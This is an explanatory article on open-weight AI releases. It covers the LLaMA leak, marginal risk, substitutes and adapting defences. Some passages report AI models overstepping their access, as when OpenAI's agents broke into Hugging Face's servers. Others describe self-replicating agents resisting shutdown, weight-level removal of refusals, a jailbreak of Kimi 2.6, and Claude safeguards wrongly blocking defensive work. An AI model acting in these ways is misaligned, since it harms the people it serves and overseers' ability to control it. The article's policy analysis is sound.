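# How long a released AI model stays dangerous: permanent release, ageing models and adapting defences

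## Open weights, and what it means for a release to be irreversible

An *open-weight model* is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek publish such models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models and keep the parameters private. Publication helps researchers and people who want to run AI on their own machines, but the company cannot reverse it. A model that helps a programmer find a flaw can help an attacker find the same flaw, so governments and researchers have argued for several years over how much this permanence should count. Some hold that a dangerous model stays dangerous for good once it is published. Others expect the danger to shrink with time because the world around the published copies keeps changing.

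### Weights and interfaces

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever text the user types in. The numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts each weight slightly over a huge number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. In a report required by a 2023 executive order, NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, describes the weights as the end result of a model's training. They take up little room. The largest version of LLaMA, a model Meta built in 2023, has about 65 billion weights, and a full copy on Hugging Face's *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* page is a 121-gigabyte file. A cheap external drive can hold several copies. Anyone who has the file can use the model without paying to train it, which is the expensive part.

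A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). The user's text goes to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. With an open-weight model, the user runs the model on their own machine or a rented one, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers.

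"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", although companies often use the two loosely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source traditionally means the code, data and methods are public too, so that others could rebuild the work from scratch. Few AI releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. This hardly matters for misuse, since an attacker needs the weights but not the training data.

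### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch their requests for signs of misuse, close their accounts, and place filters between the user and the model. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch off any filters a developer ships with an open-weight model. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals built into the model.

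People can also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, as NTIA acknowledges. Open and closed models differ more in what the developer can do after discovering a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI fixed this by going back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies they already had.

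A licence can prohibit some uses of a model, but it deters only people who fear being sued, and safety policies are seldom aimed at them. Meta's licence terms prohibit military uses, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models.

### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

Chinese laboratories led in open-weight models for most of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber abilities. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, also Chinese, regularly publish models too. A run of American and European releases followed in the autumn. In October, the US companies Nvidia and Reflection published models, and Meta released Muse Spark Open. PYMNTS's *Open Models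 Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that by early November the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, and Moonshot those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Nearly all *frontier* models, meaning the most capable at a given date, remain closed. In the ranking Mozilla reproduces for 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four open; Epoch estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by a few months on average. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a small blog's roundup, lists eight major launches between 9 and 18 November, none of which users can download. One is Qwen4-Max from Alibaba, which has published many earlier Qwen models. Meta also releases some models openly and keeps others closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security among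 the reasons for generally keeping the company's best technology closed. The article quotes no performance figures for the more advanced Muse Wonder, because Meta has given none.

### Why recall fails: the LLaMA leak

Meta did not intend a public release when it announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, governments and civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case under a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was to a torrent, a file shared through BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file can also pass pieces of it on to others, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop soon found the model available through several torrents. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The news item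 *Runaway LLaMA* describes a programmer running the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

Meta tried to contain the spread. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Within days it asked Hugging Face to take copies down, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, which is a project's public folder of files. Other users had copied that folder so often that GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403. But the folders held a script that downloaded the weights from somewhere else, so the weights stayed online after GitHub removed this convenient way to get them.

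Meta had nearly ideal conditions for recalling its model. It objected at once, its licence forbade redistribution, and the two main platforms did as it asked. Recalling a deliberately released model is harder because the developer has invited people to copy it. Mistral went further with Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and distributed the weights by torrent itself.

Copies of LLaMA are still in circulation. A third party hosts the smallest version on Hugging Face as *llama-7b*. Its page showed 193,615 downloads in a month when a search engine indexed it in February 2025, and a mirror of the page from June 2026 shows 189,033. The uploader asks that only people with Meta's approval use the files, and it is unclear whether this copy came from the leak. A download is not the same as a user, and many downloads may come from automated scripts or from researchers who want a familiar old model for comparison.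 The copy of the largest version had 270 downloads in a month in the autumn of 2026.

Developers also *fine-tune* published models, which means training them a little further on their own material, and publish the results as new models. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, names Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco among the early models that other groups made from LLaMA, and puts Vicuna's training cost at 300 dollars. Some of these models may not have come from the leak, because approved researchers also had the weights. Each is a separate file under its own name and would still work if every copy of the original disappeared.

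Such families grow quickly. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the parentage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One fairly ordinary base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to loosen from parent to child, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms, so the first developer's legal restrictions can gradually disappear.

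Takedowns still have some use. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, and NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is a company to receive a legal request. GitHub told NTIA that most files on the internet are obscure by default, and that a model spreads widely only if platforms help people find it. Casual users may therefore stop using a model after a takedown, but anyone determined enough to keep a copy or ask a stranger for one will still have it.

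### Irreversible in form and irreversible in effect

In June 2023 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak, in a letter which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They warned that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". This has held up well as a claim about the files, but much of the later dispute is about whether a model that stays available also stays dangerous.

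A release is *irreversible in form* if nobody can withdraw the published copies, and *irreversible in effect* if it goes on causing harm that would not otherwise have occurred. LLaMA's release is clearly irreversible in form. It is much harder to argue that it is still irreversible in effect, because a fraudster who wants a free text generator in late 2026 can download far better ones. The monthly download counts don't resolve this, because they show only that people still download the model, not what they do with it or would have done without it.

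Deciding what "would not otherwise have occurred" requires a comparison with a world in which the developer kept the weights private. The difference between the two worlds is the release's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what attackers could already do without it. NTIA used this approach in its report and set aside risks that weights already in circulation pose just as much. It also cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

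The effect of a release could fade in three ways even though the copies remain.

- **The model is overtaken.** Newer models do the same work better, and attackers move on to them. The old copies lose none of their ability. If the newer models are closed and well policed, however, an attacker may have good reason to stay with the old one.
- **Its targets are repaired.** The model can still find or exploit the weaknesses it could exploit on the day of release, but fewer of those weaknesses exist.
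- **Substitutes arrive.** A *substitute* is another open-weight model that gives an attacker about the same ability. From the day one appears, the attacker would have had that ability in any case.

Repair reduces the harm people suffer, but the arrival of a substitute reduces only the part attributable to the first release. Ten equivalent models leave the public no safer than one, even if the first developer is right that withholding its model would no longer change anything. Fading also applies only to new harm. If someone uses a model to kill people in the first month after its release, a substitute in the fourth month does not undo those deaths. For the gravest harms, a short period may be all that matters.

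How far defenders can repair a weakness depends on what the attacker targets. A laptop's browser is a *patchable target* because when researchers find a flaw, the maker can write a fix and send it to users over the internet, often without their noticing. A father's trust in his daughter's voice is an *unpatchable target*. If a caller who sounds like her says she is in trouble and asks for money, he may believe it, and no fix that can be made and distributed quickly will remove that weakness. Warnings help a little, but each person has to hear them, believe them and remember them under stress. The human body and equipment that nobody updates are also unpatchable targets.

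Patchable targets stay vulnerable until users install the fix. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed, during which an attacker can study the fix to learn what was broken. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

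## The view that a release is permanent in effect

Some institutions and researchers hold that a dangerous model, once published, remains a danger for about as long as copies of it exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put this most directly in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI argues that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer permanently loses the controls that a closed developer keeps over its model. The claim covers only models with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and AISI also says that open models have real benefits for privacy and research.

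Two other works use similar language, but about copies of a model, while AISI's statement is about risk. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, say open-weight models come with "no undo button". Casper and colleagues write that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

Hardly anyone disputes that copies of a released model persist. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an NVIDIA letter that more than 70 companies signed in July 2026, urges policymakers not to prohibit open weights but concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. People who think lasting copies also mean lasting risk usually argue that a model's abilities do not decline, that some attacks need to succeed only once, that defences against some of these attacks will stay weak, and that nobody can recall a model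 whose dangers are discovered late.

### Fixed abilities and changing targets

Suppose a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen. In ten years far better models will exist, but the old one will give the same guidance and the pathogen will be just as infectious. In a short blog post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues, in roughly these terms, that some abilities, above all biological ones, will be as deadly in 2035 as they are today.

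Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives a more careful version of this argument, although she rejects its conclusion. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates policies aimed at the most capable models of the day from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone engineer smallpox in a garage. A terrorist needs only a model above that level, so an old model above it stays dangerous after better ones appear. But Toner also observes that the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly after the first developer gets there, so other developers are likely to match the old model soon.

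Copies of a released model can stay as capable as they were and still become less dangerous, because defenders may repair the targets. The view that a release is permanent in effect therefore also depends on the targets staying exposed.

In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly make weapons of pandemic-level viruses from widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the production of Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, a published model with this ability would stay dangerous for a long time, because defenders could not quickly remove the weakness. The argument that a release is permanent in effect depends more on this claim about uneven defences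 than on any other. Amodei presents the claim as a concern that testing should settle before a model is released, and he opposes a ban on open models. Anthropic sells closed models, and he acknowledges that some people accuse the company of protecting its business.

The case is weaker for software, which is what AISI was writing about. AISI describes the period when only closed models have a given hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, which implies that preparation can reduce the risk. The risk could still be persistent, as AISI calls it, if it shrinks but never disappears because some organisations are slow to update and some equipment never gets a fix. Toner also accepts that it may prove extremely hard to overhaul security at the companies that run critical infrastructure. However, AISI's tests do not measure how the risk changes as defenders adapt. They record what models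 could do on the day of testing, on simulated networks with no active defenders. "Persistent" is AISI's judgement about what follows from losing control of the weights, and it is a reasonable one for neglected systems.

### Attacks that need to succeed only once

Most misuse causes damage in small amounts. A fraudster who uses a model to write scam messages needs many victims, and banks and police can learn from the early cases. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid, by contrast, could do enormous damage the first time. Toner accepts this part of the argument. She thinks enough people would attempt such attacks, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. According to the summary of *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

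Open weights matter here because an attacker who has downloaded a model can try every day for years to get help with a weapon without the developer seeing the failed attempts.

The long-run danger of a permanent release depends on whether the yearly risk holds steady, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a release adds a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic attack. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1% but halves every year as defences improve, the twenty-year total is only about 2%, and half of it falls in the first year.

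Because an attack needs to succeed only once, a small yearly risk is worth worrying about if it lasts, and even a brief risk is worth worrying about if the harm is bad enough. This doesn't tell us whether the risk from a release lasts. A brief but grave risk is a good argument against publishing a model, but it doesn't show that the effect of publishing is permanent.

### Dangers discovered after release

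A developer may publish a model believing it is safe and be wrong. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without systematic testing first, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

Casper and colleagues explain why testing can miss such a threshold. Users can change an open model in many ways after downloading it, such as fine-tuning it, removing parts of it or merging it with another model, but researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning. A little extra training, or a method that lets the model reason for longer, has sometimes raised performance well above what the developer advertised. Even a model built to resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning might give way within minutes, for tens of dollars. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported testing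 harmful fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines, a US company, has since reported a similar test of its own open-weight model, Inkling.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes two cases that came to light in September 2026. Anthropic revealed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, reported them, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. In the same month Mindgard, a security firm, got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot and has not heard back. Even a quick fix would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic's options were also limited, because a ban does not erase what a user has already learned.

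A developer can delay publishing a model but cannot undo publication. Although Thinking Machines favours openness and has published two models, it argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a model too risky to release today may become acceptable later as defences improve. Waiting is therefore useful whenever the developer is unsure and expects to learn more. Both Thinking Machines and Casper and colleagues suggest releasing in stages, starting with supervised access for a limited group and publishing the weights last, if at all. Waiting also has a drawback, because defenders build better tools by working with capable models. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay useful.

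A developer therefore cannot correct its own mistake, but other people sometimes can. If a published model turns out to be good at exploiting a particular program, the program's maker can fix the flaw. If it turns out to be good at designing pathogens, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more strictly, as Toner suggests. Whether these measures are fast or complete enough depends on the target. The possibility of discovering a dangerous ability after release is also no reason to think that any particular model is dangerous, and harmless models cannot be recalled either.

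### Models that act on their own

In all the cases so far, a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. A separate worry, which researchers call *loss of control*, is that a model might pursue aims nobody gave it and that people might be unable to stop it. This applies to *agents*, models set up to take actions on a computer as well as answer questions.

To keep itself running, an agent would have to copy its weights to new machines, pay for computing or steal access to it, and restart elsewhere whenever somebody shut down a copy. Such an agent would be even harder to recall than LLaMA, which stays in circulation only because people choose to keep it. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of the developer's computers, whereas an open model's weights are already outside, and a reckless user could start the process on purpose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's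 servers in July 2026, OpenAI alone held the weights and could stop using the models, but no company could do that for every copy of an open-weight model.

Criminals abandon an old model when a better one comes along, which is one of the usual reasons to expect the danger to fade. That reason would not apply to a system that maintained itself, because it would keep running whether or not anyone still wanted it.

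Toner acknowledges that her case for relying on adaptation does not cover this risk. She expects people to cope with AI misuse because they have long experience of new technologies that give bad actors stronger tools. She is "much less sanguine" that adapting would work against machines more capable than people, since no one has experience of those. This is a significant concession, because she otherwise argues against trying to stop models spreading. Her argument does not settle whether any published model could maintain itself, or for how long.

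There is little evidence on whether a released AI system could survive while people were trying to remove it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks simplified self-replication, but a simplified test cannot show that a system would survive those attempts. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had an outside group, Apollo Research, test it for scheming and sabotage, and Apollo found nothing that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open models. An old system would also have to withstand people using newer and more capable systems to find and remove it. It might become as manageable as an old computer worm, or it might already have done too much damage by then.

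### What a holder must show about one release

There is little history to test the view against. Özcan and colleagues conceded in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. But several of the cases it cites come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could see what their customers were doing. Nobody can monitor a model running on a private machine in this way, so the shortage of documented cases involving open-weight models is only weak evidence of safety. There is also at least one clear exception. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

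Even when a danger lasts, any one release may be responsible for only part of it. Özcan and colleagues give a relevant example, though they use it to criticise uneven safety standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was scoring higher on general benchmarks. If R1 was equally useful to a weapon-maker, later open models at that level added little danger. But as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general benchmarks do not match the undisclosed tests behind Anthropic's warning. Two models with similar overall scores may differ greatly on the task an attacker cares about.

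To assess whether Inkling would add to the risk from existing open models, Thinking Machines trained versions that would comply with harmful requests and compared them with those models on tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. It also considered whether Inkling would be easier to misuse because it handles images and sound and is easy to customise. The company found no material added risk and published the weights. If those findings are right, someone who believes that dangerous abilities last for ever would have little reason to object to Inkling in particular, because people could already download models at least as strong.

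Anyone who argues that a particular release is permanent in effect has to show that the model helps with a specific harm in a way no other open model does, and that no substitute would have appeared soon anyway. If a substitute would have appeared six months later, the release is responsible for six months of extra access, even if the target stays exposed for fifty years. But harm that began in those months and continued by itself, such as an epidemic or a self-maintaining agent, would still be a permanent effect of the release.

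People who hold this view can also defend a broader claim, that the world is permanently worse off once anyone publishes a given dangerous ability. AISI's sentence is easier to defend when read this way, because substitutes are then part of the problem rather than an excuse. But this reading supports rules that bind every developer, because one company holding back alone would achieve much less. Amodei similarly says that the safety testing he wants for all sufficiently capable models would have to be global and include China to be effective.

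## The view that one release changes little because equivalents follow

People who expect equivalent models to follow quickly think a single decision to publish hardly matters. They argue that a developer that holds back alone delays attackers by only a few months and denies the model to everyone who would have put it to good use.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a neutral blog essay from August 2026, gives the slogan of open-model supporters as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Supporters expect bad people to get open models regardless, and they want good people to have them for defence. CBS News describes a case that supports their argument about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed Claude models, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked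 it. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

The companies behind the July letter on open weights made the same point about defenders. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 prompted the letter by nearly matching American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Google and OpenAI signed it, although both keep their best models closed.

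### Measuring what a release adds

To judge whether a release changes much, a developer has to estimate its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating it for one kind of misuse at a time. One of the paper's examples is fake sexual images of real people.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case it is individuals or online groups who make images of acquaintances and public figures.
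2. Establish how much of this happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop, and later face-swapping tools. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, people with no technical skill can use it. Real victims had already come forward.
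5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Many image models run on a laptop or a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, though platforms can crack down on versions tailored to this purpose.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They judged the added risk to be low in a second example, automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. But they assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much more doubtful now that GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, so the low estimate for the models of early 2024 should not be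 applied to those of late 2026.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six therefore had not shown that open models add risk, though this doesn't mean the added risk is small.

How much a release changes depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot compared with a web search and almost nothing compared with an open model that people can already download. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for hypothetical comparisons, and the claim that equivalents will follow depends on one, because the equivalents don't exist yet. A developer whose model trails other open models can point to what is already available, but one whose model leads them has to rely on a forecast, which is much easier to get wrong.

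Kapoor and colleagues caution that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers first modified the model to be as capable in biology and hacking as they could make it, assuming that a skilled, well-funded attacker might do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the modified versions and the ordinary model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, it also compares them with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

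The comparison with o3 mainly checked how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with other open models showed what attackers could already download. The modified gpt-oss performed as follows on OpenAI's own biology tests.

| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
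|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

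SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. The modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's case on hacking therefore rested on gpt-oss being too weak to be very dangerous, not on the availability of substitutes.

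Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological ability without substantially advancing what open models could do. They say this contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the point more firmly, reporting that on most tests at least one existing open model, unmodified, came close to the modified gpt-oss.

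OpenAI had not modified the rival models in the same way or given them the same tools. With equal treatment they would probably have scored higher, which makes the finding of a small added risk more believable. But many of the differences were within the margin of error, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that test scores don't measure other things that might matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to run.

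Outsiders could check only part of this. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for "High" biological ability in advance but did not share them, so nobody outside the company can verify that gpt-oss fell below them.

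In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that a comparison with existing models is "based on a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. This is a fair complaint about the industry, but it also suggests that OpenAI was right about its own model, since attackers would have waited only a few weeks for something similar if OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private.

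This was an easy case, though, because gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other open models. The same evidence could not support a release that advanced open models by a year.

Z.ai has since built marginal risk into the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The framework matches the amount of testing to how a model compares with the leading closed models. Models that exceed them need the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those well below them need only lighter checks.

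The closed frontier is a questionable baseline for judging the risk a release adds, because a criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI would ban gains from a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors. A model can therefore trail the closed ones and still add considerable risk. Tse and colleagues partly address this by recommending that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses fixed danger thresholds. They also recommend releasing in stages when the risk is tolerable only with precautions. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last.

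### Lambert's case against the alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, and gave only a few partners access. Some commentators responded that an equally strong open model would arrive before the world's software was ready for it. Nathan Lambert answered them the same week in his newsletter on open models, Interconnects, with a post titled *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

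Lambert points out that people have raised such alarms before. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and GPT-4 prompted similar worries about open models in 2023, but both alarms passed. That history is a good reason to ask for specific evidence, but it is a poor guide to models that can do things GPT-2 and GPT-4 could not. Lambert largely accepts this. He finds the threat to software more tangible than the earlier fears about biology, and thinks it may be a line that open models should not cross. He also says that open image generators crossed such a line some time ago by making sexual deepfakes easy to produce.

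He also argues that few people could afford to run a model like Mythos. He guesses that it would need around a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, but warns readers not to treat the figure as fact. On this estimate, the best attackers would get better tools, but the average teenager would not. A government or a successful ransomware gang could still afford the model, and might need it for only a few days.

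The cost argument is also in tension with the claim that equivalents soon follow. Lambert expects very large models to be hard to train as well as expensive to run, so fewer developers could supply a substitute and each release would matter more. If Kimi K3 came close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reports, substitutes may be easier to produce than he thought, but the price will also keep out fewer attackers.

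Lambert's last argument is about national policy. He writes that if the United States stopped building open models, another country would become the centre of the technology, and that "there's no way to fully kill open models". This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but it applies less well to a single release. Even if other countries are sure to release models with a given ability eventually, they may not be able to do so soon. Lambert calls the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities "a total blessing", because it gives people time to watch what the newest systems can do. A developer that releases a model well before others could match it would shorten that time.

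### What a developer gives up by waiting

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, relies much less on the availability of equivalent models. It criticises OpenAI and Meta for moving towards publishing only models that trail the best closed ones. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Such measures include banks blocking suspicious payments and suppliers controlling the ingredients of weapons. The commentary also warns that if the best models stay closed, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies they cannot inspect.

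The commentary would accept a requirement for outside testing before release. Its evidence is now its weakest point. In August 2025 it could call the advantage that the best models gave bad actors negligible, but that is no longer a reasonable description of what they offer hackers.

The commentary also says that open alternatives to frontier models "aren't inevitable", because such models cost so much to build. If so, a developer can't assume that somebody else will publish an equivalent. If an equivalent does appear six months later, it brings most of the benefits as well as the risks, because small firms and researchers get a comparable model just as attackers do. A developer who argues that publishing only brings the risks forward must therefore accept that waiting only delays most of the benefits.

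Some benefits do depend on the particular release. Outsiders can examine a model's inner workings only if they have its weights, and they can't check what that model does by studying a different one. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them. Nobody can recall a published copy, which helps scientists repeat experiments later.

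### Many releases together

Suppose five developers publish equally dangerous models within a few weeks of each other. Each can truthfully say that attackers would still have had the other four models if it had kept its own private. But together the five releases gave attackers an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one developer could have changed, but adding up the five estimates would miss nearly all the harm.

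The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a substantial total. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as each increase.

Substitutes also make a dangerous ability harder to get rid of. A takedown can deter casual users from one model, but when companies in several countries have published their own versions, it has to reach all of them and everything users have built from them. Better safeguards on the next model don't help either, because attackers can keep using older models. Kapoor and colleagues expect this with image generators, where "already-released models will continue to be misused" even if later ones have robust protections. The ability is therefore likely to last longer when many equivalents exist, which is also when a developer can more easily say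 that its own release made no difference.

Astral Codex Ten argues against spending political effort on restrictions now, because governments will act after a first, smaller disaster, such as a wave of expensive hacks or an AI-assisted attack that kills two people. The essay concedes that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes before a large one. Even if a smaller disaster did come first, a ban would stop only new releases and leave earlier models in circulation, so it would come in time only if nobody had already released a model capable of the larger attack.

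## The view that the danger fades if defenders use the time

Some people expect attackers to get a dangerous model sooner or later, and care more about how everyone else prepares before then. People who call a release permanent and people who call it unimportant argue mostly about who can get such a model. Toner (2025), in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, calls the time available to prepare an *adaptation buffer*, which runs from a capability's first appearance at the frontier until it is widely available. If defenders use this time well, a model may do much less harm when it is published than it would have done a year earlier.

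### Why Toner rejects indefinite restriction

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping models that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious people indefinitely. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard model weights, and safeguards would make models less likely to help with an attack. Toner is open to each measure but thinks they cannot achieve that goal, because any given AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.

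She imagines a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss more and more. With AI, she writes, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

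Falling costs undermine restrictions on every model that can do a particular thing (a *fixed-capability target*) much more than restrictions on the most capable models of the day (a *frontier target*). Export controls on chips might limit how many developers can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model needs, but they won't stop someone from assembling eight. Helping a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, so a government would have to control more and more people as costs fall.

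Some supporters of open models are content to conclude that restriction would fail. Toner thinks this conclusion does nothing to reduce the danger, and that defenders need another plan.

### How abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

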